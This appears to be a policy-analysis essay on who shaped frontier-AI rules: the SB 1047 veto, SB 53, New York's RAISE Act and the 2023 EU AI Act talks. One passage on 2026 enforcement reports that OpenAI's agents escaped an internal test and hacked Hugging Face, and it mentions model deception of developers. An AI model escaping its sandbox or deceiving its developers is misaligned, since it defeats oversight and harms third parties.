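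In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they help develop it and campaign for it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with three sponsors: Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Gorrell, who sides with the bill's opponents, says in *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley* that the Center for AI Safety all but wrote it. The Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to the effective altruism movement. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, had also launched a company that might have sold compliance services under the bill. A week after Gorrell's outlet reported his stake in the company, he said he would give it up.

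The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, traces CalCompute to Economic Security Project Action. The sponsors and Wiener therefore had a good deal of control over the agenda. Before any large AI company objected in public, they had settled which bill legislators would consider.

### What critics won before the veto

Critics got SB 1047 changed in August, before the better-known veto, and the evidence of who was responsible is stronger for those changes than for the veto.

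The July text required developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. That month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he narrowed it. The decisive vote came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments by 11 to 3, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the official history.

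The text printed four days later had no perjury clause and no Frontier Model Division. Developers would send the attorney general a statement of compliance instead. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Lovely notes in *Lies and deception* that the safety standard fell from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

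Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, credits Anthropic with a large part in these amendments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had also attacked the perjury clause and the Division, in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. By the measure of preference attainment, both companies would get credit. But Anthropic offered something in return, while Andreessen Horowitz wanted the bill to fail. Wiener told KQED that he had met his loudest opponents but made changes in response to "constructive critiques".

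The Context Fund, an open-source group, told Gorrell that it asked Wiener's office for amendments for about a month from late March and got none. Wiener probably valued an offer of support more than an objection, although the Context Fund also asked much earlier, when he was under less pressure. The perjury clause had so many critics that it might have been removed without Anthropic's involvement. The limit on suing before a catastrophe is easier to attribute to Anthropic, because Brice says it resulted from the company's involvement.

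Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but it stopped short of endorsing it.

### From a 32–1 vote to a veto

In late March, a Senate committee's staff analysis listed 41 organisations supporting the bill and nine trade associations opposing it. Three Senate committees passed it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May.

At a summit in San Francisco that month, Newsom said California could end up in a perilous position "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object." Korte and Gardiner (2024), in Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy*, quoted the remark in late June and reported that Meta and Google had mostly let trade groups speak for them until a few weeks earlier.

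The companies and investors then began to oppose the bill openly. On 19 June, Midha (2024) made Andreessen Horowitz's case to the public in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, and the firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator published a letter from 140 startup founders. Meta and Google wrote to legislators and to Newsom's staff. In a 14-page letter in August, Andreessen Horowitz argued, among other things, that the bill would burden startups, favour closed models over open-source ones, and violate the US Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce.

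On 6 August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the bill would devastate open-source developers. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it. Their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), warned of risks to the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit". The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful". On 21 August OpenAI published a letter opposing the bill, and Anthropic sent its cautiously favourable one. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, endorsed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision a "tough call".

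The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 on 29 August. (Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15 and 29–9, perhaps from an early count.) The Senate's vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six short of the 54 needed.

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. Employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it, as did the actors' union. More than a hundred Hollywood figures then asked Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, asked for a veto in an AI-generated rock song.

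At a Salesforce conference in mid-September, Newsom said the bill could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. He told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, "I don't want to lose that competitiveness." The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that he listened backstage to two leaders in the field argue about whether he should sign.

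Newsom vetoed the bill a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but said new rules must rest on evidence. The same day, he named Li among the experts who would help design them.

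### Who is telling the story

Most accounts of the veto come from people who supported or opposed the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blames tech money, as do Jacobin and Astral Codex Ten. Gorrell quotes an opponent who was glad that "reasonable and informed voices prevailed". Blaming money lets supporters avoid asking whether the bill had faults, and opponents naturally prefer to think they won the argument.

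Admissions that are awkward for the writer's own side are more useful. Gorrell writes that lawmakers began to oppose the bill in public after "behind-the-scenes work from Silicon Valley executives". Astral Codex Ten concedes that it doesn't fully understand why Ron Conway, an investor and major Newsom donor, opposed the bill. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner, told Fortune (2024) after the veto that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias. He was admitting to a well-known interest in the result, not to having caused it.

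The best neutral account is White and Korte's (2024) Politico article, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. They interviewed people on both sides and found plenty of evidence about access and motives. But nobody in the article describes the decision from inside the governor's office. Newsom's side appears only in his public remarks and in a spokesperson's rejection of the "friend-or-enemy framing". State law also exempts the governor's correspondence from public records requests, so the lack of an incriminating email proves almost nothing.

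### Pressure from companies and investors

If pressure changed Newsom's mind, the opponents must have been able to reach him while he was deciding. The explanation easily passes this hoop test. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. Capitol Weekly's *No. 30 Jason Kinney* says he and Newsom have been close for decades, and KQED's *As the Revolving Door Turns, a Capitol Fixer Is Poised to Ascend* describes him as a key member of Newsom's 2018 transition team. But the hire doesn't show that lobbying changed Newsom's mind, because a firm with $35 billion under management would try to hire a friend of the governor whether or not the friend could change the result.

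The lobbying disclosures are only weak evidence of who stopped the bill. The Los Angeles Times found that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state from January to June, but that total covers dozens of other policies besides SB 1047 and excludes the ten weeks before the bill reached Newsom. The campaign donations are also not specific to SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall attempt. This gave him a reason to listen to them on every technology bill, including the ones he signed against the industry's wishes.

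In his most quoted remark on SB 1047, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that it was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he was sincere, he was still undecided in mid-September and someone could have persuaded him. But a governor who had already decided on a veto would also want to look open-minded while actors and scientists were writing to him. Newsom didn't say who was calling, and supporters were calling too. The remark is also weak evidence of who influenced the veto, though it is stronger than the lobbying totals.

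Lovely traces the spread of two claims that the bill's supporters say were false: that developers had to prove their models could never be misused, and that a shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. The open-source claim went from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, who didn't mention in her article that the firm had invested in her company. The House Democrats and Pelosi then cited Li, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House Democrats. A shared error is strong evidence of copying, because people are much less likely to make the same mistake independently than to reach the same opinion.

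However, it shows how arguments reached Congress, not how they reached Newsom. His veto message doesn't mention open source, shutdown rules or liability, which were among Andreessen Horowitz's main complaints. It does overlap with one point in the firm's letter, that regulation normally begins when a company offers a product to consumers. That view was common among critics of the bill, so the overlap is weak evidence that he got it from the firm.

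### Cover from national Democrats

Another possibility is that Lofgren, Pelosi and the others made it safe for a Democratic governor to veto a bill that Democrats had passed. The wording of the veto message slightly supports this. The House letter complained that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation and deepfakes. Newsom's message called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and referred to "demonstrable risks". Both phrases are clichés of technology policy, so this too is weak evidence, but the message resembles the House letter more closely than it resembles Andreessen Horowitz's.

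The dates count against the idea that the Democrats changed Newsom's mind, since his warning in May came three months before their letter. They could still have given him cover, making him more comfortable with a decision he was already inclined to make. If so, he would probably have cited them in his veto message, and he didn't. But he may have thought it unwise to present a state decision as one made in Washington, so the omission is only slight evidence against cover.

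Direct appeals to legislators from the same people had already failed. Lofgren wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, whose district overlaps with hers, and contacted other lawmakers before a key vote, but Rivas voted for the bill.

### What Newsom already believed about the industry

The best-supported explanation is that Newsom thought AI companies were too valuable to California to risk driving them away. He said something like this in May, in his annual address in June, and in September. Jim Wunderman, who leads a Bay Area business coalition, told White and Korte that Newsom knows technology is "the major business of the state". Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, pointed to the state's dependence on income tax from the industry.

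This is structural power. Newsom didn't need technology companies to tell him that they pay for much of the state budget, or that some of them, including Musk's, had threatened to leave or had already left. For this to explain his veto, he needed only to know that the companies disliked SB 1047, and the trade associations had made that clear by March.

If his leanings were that visible, informed people should have been able to predict the veto. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, did. He said in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, written while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, that the governor was "not interested in prioritizing attacks on tech". The explanation therefore passes a modest hoop test. Kovacevich's forecast is better evidence than comments made after the veto, but he was also lobbying for a veto, and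 predicting one in public is a way of encouraging it.

Newsom doesn't always side with the industry. He signed a bill against "addictive feeds" for children that the Chamber of Progress opposed, and 17 AI bills on narrower subjects such as deepfakes. But he twice vetoed bills that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks. He seems to accept rules on what a technology does to children or voters but dislike ones that might slow its development, such as SB 1047.

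The explanation that Newsom vetoed the bill because of his political ambitions is harder to test. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that a governor thinking of the presidency would be scared to anger technology donors. That is plausible, but an ambitious governor also cares about voters, actors and unions. Astral Codex Ten reports a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25. Newsom's ambitions could also have explained a decision to sign, so the veto itself is no evidence for this explanation.

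### Agreement with the critics

Newsom may also have thought the bill was bad. It had serious critics. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) summarises the worry that mandatory audits would make companies liable under safety standards that didn't exist yet, but also notes that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care.

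Newsom's stated reasons are less convincing as the whole explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and analyzed the veto message line by line on his blog thezvi, points out that Newsom worried in September about a chilling effect on small developers, then objected two weeks later that the bill left out their models. Mowshowitz doubts that a broader bill would have had a better chance. He is probably right, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out developers of the most advanced models.

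The message makes more sense as an argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Someone who held that view could object that SB 1047 both burdened harmless uses of large models and ignored harmful uses of small ones. Mowshowitz thinks the view is wrong but concedes that Newsom's central point isn't nonsense.

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office didn't engage with his as the bill moved through the legislature. If so, that is strong evidence against the merits explanation, because a governor who shared the bill's aims but disliked its design would normally ask for a different design. Newsom's office does negotiate sometimes. When he vetoed the 2024 truck bill, he said he had offered several amendments and the bill's authors had refused them. Wiener had a motive to make the governor look unreasonable, but Newsom's staff could easily have contradicted him if he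 was wrong. The office may have been silent for another reason, such as expecting the bill to die in committee.

### How far the evidence moves the odds

The explanations overlap, so it helps to ask whether Newsom would have signed the bill without the campaign of open letters, new lobbyists and appeals to Congress that began in June. The campaign doesn't include the objections that trade associations had already filed in the spring. Either the campaign was decisive, or he would have vetoed the bill anyway, out of concern for the industry or on the merits.

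Three pieces of evidence separate these possibilities to some degree. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Probability if the campaign was decisive | Probability if he would have vetoed anyway | Likelihood ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His warning in May | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| His office did not negotiate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 to 1 |
| The "last person on the call" remark | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 1.2 to 3 |

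From even starting odds, the central values give

$$0.5 \times 0.67 \times 2 \approx 0.67$$

or odds of about 2 to 3, which is a 40 percent chance that the campaign was decisive. The least favourable values for the campaign give 15 percent and the most favourable give 71 percent.

The table leaves out Kovacevich's forecast because he based it on what Newsom had been saying, so it adds little once the May warning is included. It leaves out Kinney because the firm would probably have hired him in either case.

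The evidence would barely change anyone's mind. A reader who began 80 percent sure that the campaign was decisive would end about 73 percent sure, and one who began at 20 percent would end at 14. Someone without a strong prior opinion could fairly conclude that Newsom was slightly more likely than not to have vetoed the bill anyway, but that conclusion depends heavily on the May remark. If he says the same thing to every audience about every technology bill, the remark is weaker evidence and the odds are close to even. A dated staff memo recommending a veto or a signature would be stronger evidence than all three items together.

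### Why the campaign failed in the legislature

Industry was powerful enough to get a veto, so it is strange that it couldn't stop the bill sooner. *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047*, a forum post written before the veto, expected such a bill to die within its first three committees. It suggested that industry had less power than people thought, had started late, or was saving its effort for the governor.

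By the end, more than 150 companies, groups and individuals opposed the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News. In March, supporters had outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. Most of the opposition therefore formed after the Senate first voted. It still had some effect in the Senate, where votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had weakened it in between. His amendments gave legislators who had already supported the bill a reason not to switch.

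Industry had more success in the legislature against other bills that summer. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew a bill against AI discrimination after the Senate cut it back. According to KQED, nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including a health insurer, a dating app and drug makers. A bill to fine social media companies for harming children came out of Senate Appropriations with changes close to what Meta had recommended, and its author shelved it too. SB 1047 threatened far fewer businesses and faced a friendlier committee, since Buffy Wicks, who chaired Assembly Appropriations, was a longtime ally of Wiener.

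Unlike a legislator, Governor Newsom answers for the whole state budget, and one person can be easier to win over than a majority of 80 legislators. Korte and Gardiner noticed in June that warnings about damage to the industry weren't persuading legislators but might persuade Newsom. White and Korte report that critics put more of their hopes in him after each vote.

Legislators may have made the same calculation. If they expected a veto, they could vote for a popular bill without living with its consequences, which would make the 48 to 16 vote a poor measure of support. No legislator has said so in these accounts, though few would admit it. Newsom also never publicly threatened a veto, as Connecticut's governor had done to kill a similar bill that year. A threat might have ended the fight in June. His silence is equally consistent with being undecided and with hoping the legislature would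 spare him the decision.

### Was Pelosi asked?

Pelosi's statement was the most surprising intervention, because national party leaders rarely oppose a state bill by a legislator from their own party. Any influence it had on Newsom should be credited partly to companies or donors only if they asked her to make it.

Pelosi had her own reasons to oppose the bill. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress, and many observers expected her daughter Christine to want the seat. White and Korte report that people widely saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to undercut him. She also represented San Francisco, where many AI companies are based, and might have thought the bill bad for her district. Astral Codex Ten adds that her investments were weighted towards AI, but offers no evidence that they influenced her decision.

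The evidence that someone asked her is circumstantial. Conway was close to her and opposed the bill. Her statement cited Li's article and the House letter, so someone had shown her the critics' case, though her own staff could easily have found both. The statement came a day after the letter, which suggests coordination with Lofgren's group more than with any company, and members of the same state delegation talk to one another constantly.

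None of this clearly favours either account. Messages between Pelosi's office and Conway, Lofgren or the companies in the first half of August could settle it, as could a dated draft of her statement. The rivalry with Wiener could explain why she spoke even if the industry didn't ask her to.

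## Why narrower versions of SB 1047 became law in California and New York

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the biggest AI developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, but it leaves out most of what companies had fought in 2024. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, and then replaced most of it with California's text because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted. In both states, the most important cuts were made in private talks, not in recorded votes.

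### What comparing the two California bills can test

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a narrower bill in 2025. He had much the same technology donors both times, the same dependence on the industry's taxes and the same presidential prospects, so none of these can explain the different outcomes by itself. If his donors or ambitions had been enough to cause the 2024 veto, they would be expected to cause another in 2025.

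The comparison is weaker at showing what did make the difference, because several things changed at once. The text was milder, Anthropic supported the bill, the other big developers complained mostly in private, and a panel of experts had reported. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these four changes. A factor that stayed the same may also have mattered in combination with one that changed. For example, donors who would fight a ban on releasing unsafe models may not bother to fight a disclosure rule.

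SB 1047 and SB 53 are also not independent cases. Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing what Newsom had rejected, so the veto was one of the causes of the later bill.

### From the expert group to the bill

After the veto, Newsom asked three people for advice on regulating AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published its final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check. That included whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party evaluations of models.

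The state Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the bill contained the rules that later made it contentious. Senator Scott Wiener added those rules on 9 July and credited the expert group, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July draft also required outside audits from 2030.

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which released it on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it. A much longer set of changes followed on 5 September. The table compares the resulting law with the final version of SB 1047.

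| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Published with redactions, and the attorney general could ask for the full text | Published with redactions |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | Dropped |
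| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
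| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

### Who asked for the cuts

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including removing the audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowering the maximum fine from $10 million. The list is good evidence that opponents obtained these changes, because committee staff wrote it within a week of the last amendments and had no obvious reason to mislead. It doesn't show which opponents obtained which change.

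The expert group can't have been responsible for two of the main changes, the removal of audits and the $500 million revenue threshold. It had recommended outside evaluation, and it had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. Three trade associations, including the state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, quoted that warning in a letter objecting to the $500 million threshold, so they are unlikely to have asked for it, unless the objection was a tactic to bring small firms into the opposition. Venture investors had more to gain from the threshold, since their startups often have little revenue. An abstract of DiFeliciantonio's *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (2025) credits large companies and venture capital groups with removing the audits and raising the threshold. That fits,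 but the abstract is weak evidence because it was written by AI.

Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet. When the reporter asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". The legislature later refused to release the documents, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

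Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 by the Assembly's hearing on 11 September. In its letter, which the committee printed, the company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic already published a safety policy and a report on each model, so the law would require little change from it and would stop competitors from cutting back on theirs. The letter also describes confidential reports on models that developers use internally, a provision added in the late amendments. It is unknown whether Anthropic would also have endorsed the July draft, which included audits.

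OpenAI was less enthusiastic. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that in August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a weaker version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules that are at least as strict as California's. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed a "path toward harmonization" with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to Tech Policy Press. The companies the law would bind had mostly stopped objecting, but some of their trade groups, such as the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

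### What the signature changes about the veto

Newsom's signing of the narrower bill is weak evidence about whether the industry's campaign caused the 2024 veto. If the campaign caused it, he would probably sign a bill that provoked a quieter campaign, and if he vetoed SB 1047 because he feared for the industry, he would probably sign one that cost the industry little. If the chance of a signature was 0.85 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises the earlier estimate that the campaign was decisive from 40 percent to 41 percent.

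Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 weakens the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. He complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored high-risk uses, but the same is true of SB 53, whose main duties fall on just five companies by the Public Press's count. If those objections had been decisive, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. He could still argue that SB 53 is different because it sets no technical standards and follows a report he had commissioned. The bill's merits can therefore explain the veto only if he objected to the state telling developers how safe a model must be.

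Even that form of the explanation fits poorly with Newsom's verdict that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", which *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes in arguing for stronger rules. If he had held out for a better design, he would probably sound more satisfied. The remark fits a governor who signed about as much regulation as he thought the industry would accept.

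Wiener's dealings with Newsom's office also slightly strengthen concern for the industry as an explanation for the veto. Wiener had complained that the office did not engage with him over SB 1047. In the governor's 2025 signing statement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". He later told KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that they had worked to produce a bill "that he would sign", meaning Newsom. The office could negotiate when it wanted a bill, so its silence in 2024 looks more like a lack of interest in having one.

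### Evidence, delay or influence

A governor can appoint experts to learn something, postpone a decision, or get the advice he already wants. If Newsom had only wanted to postpone, he would have had no reason to sign a bill three months after the report. The delay still left California without any of these rules for another year.

The group's evidence seems to have changed the text less than Wiener's press release suggests. SB 1047 had already required safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. Transformer noted that the group mostly recommended policies that Newsom had just vetoed, and said little about legal liability. Legislators then ignored the group's advice on audits and company size.

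Its authority was more useful. In a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the sponsors of SB 53 matched provisions of the bill to passages in the report. Anthropic cited the group to support the bill, and the trade associations cited it to oppose the bill. The group's authority also let Newsom sign a bill much like the one he had rejected without saying he had been wrong.

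He also had some influence over the advice, since he chose the three leaders, and they focused on the most advanced models because that was how they understood his request. But a group that only repeated the industry's views would be unlikely to have recommended outside evaluation. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, according to the author notes in Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of the law's first year that he co-wrote. He took the job after the law passed, so it is very weak evidence about his earlier recommendations, unless he and Anthropic were already discussing it in 2025.

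### New York's law changed after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept more of SB 1047's ideas. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including some that had not yet hurt anyone. Fines ran up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an earlier amendment had already removed outside audits and whistleblower protections, so the June text is not an untouched baseline for comparison either.

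A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill. She can also sign a bill as it stands in return for a promise from legislative leaders to pass a second bill that changes it, known as a "chapter amendment". Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven, more often than any of her predecessors.

In December Governor Hochul's office sent the sponsors a marked-up copy that replaced the entire act with SB 53's language. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who summed up the message as "Take it or leave it". Before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, the legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and obtained a new state office to oversee developers, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the rule that based coverage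 on companies' computing spending, and the maximum fines fell by 90 percent.

The 72-hour deadline is a smaller win for the sponsors than it looks, because the rewritten bill requires developers to report fewer thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The June bill required a report if the theft raised the risk of serious harm. The Public Press found that the rewrite copied California's definition, which requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

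Gounardes told the Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not change its mind. This is strong evidence, because he was in the talks and was admitting a defeat. The office's reasons are less clear. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) credits technology lobbyists, who argued that companies needed the same rules in every state. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had also said it wanted the act to look more like California's law.

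Donations and political spending are weaker evidence of who influenced the outcome. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway held fundraisers for Hochul, but Bores also co-hosted one, which raised nearly $250,000. Industry groups paid for advertisements against the bill, and a super PAC attacked Bores's campaign for Congress. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, but we would expect that denial whether or not it was true.

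Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's version went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's own wording, which counts against the simplest lobbying explanation. Hochul may have been responding to other companies, or she may have wanted a finished text that another Democratic governor had signed and that the companies already had to follow. The argument for uniform rules and the convenience of copying would both have led her to SB 53, so the outcome doesn't show which one influenced her.

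In either case, the content came from California. The Public Press found that the borrowed provisions match California's text by about 95 percent. Whoever obtained the September cuts to SB 53 therefore also influenced New York's law, perhaps without lobbying anyone in Albany.

Recorded votes show almost none of this. The New York Senate passed the rewrite 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Gounardes himself had introduced it, so a researcher with only the roll calls would conclude that he wanted it. The California Senate's votes were almost identical for the final SB 1047 (30 to 9), which had audits and a ban on unsafe releases, and the final SB 53 (29 to 8), which had neither.

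### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

Hochul signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not enforce the law in 2026.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, a state emergency official told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The attorney general opened an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company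 was complying with the law.

Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he was running for Congress on his record at the time. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom has also signed SB 813, the voluntary scheme for outside assessments. In December, Bauer-Kahan and the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, put forward a bill to strengthen SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the new bill to pass in roughly its present form.

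Wiener had predicted early in the year, in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor. This hints that Newsom was the obstacle in 2025. If his successor signs a bill that includes audits, the evidence for this will be somewhat stronger. But the hack has also made audits easier to defend, so that comparison, too, would involve more than a change of governor.

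## Who shaped Europe's rules for general-purpose AI in 2023

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on binding rules for general-purpose AI models late on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of closed talks. Parliament probably did most to make the rules binding, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy probably did most to make them lighter than Parliament wanted. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied their governments for lighter rules. It isn't clear from the public evidence whether the governments would have sought them without the lobbying.

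### The text at each stage

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. It set strict duties for companies selling software that screened job applicants, for example, and none for those selling spam filters. It had no clear place for the developer of a model that could do either job. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out the gap in August 2021. The institute campaigned for rules on such models.

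Negotiators then changed direction several times. Most of the stages in this table come from *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that compares the successive drafts.

| Date | Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None specific to them |
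| June 2022 | Draft by France, then chairing the Council | Some of the rules for high-risk uses, unless the developer ruled out all such uses |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Similar rules, with the details left to a later act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Binding duties for all foundation models, including open-source ones |
| October 2023 | Tiered plan | Duties for foundation models in general, and outside vetting for the most capable |
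| 18 November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | A code of conduct, with no sanctions at first |
| 20 November 2023 | Commission's compromise | Two tiers, with heavier duties above $10^{26}$ training operations |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Two tiers, with heavier duties above $10^{25}$ training operations |

Parliament's text would have made developers of foundation models show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

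Italy, France and Germany wanted none of this in the law. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in an unofficial position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), as quoted in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets on their models' intended uses and on tests for bias. Officials could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

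Under the final deal, as Uuk summarises it, every developer must document its models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source developers have only the last two duties, unless their model poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

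The $10^{25}$ threshold refers to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, pointed out that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold for the upper tier at the time. Because the threshold is fixed, it covers more models as developers use more computing power, so the rule was stricter than it seemed in early 2024.

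### Stronger or weaker than what?

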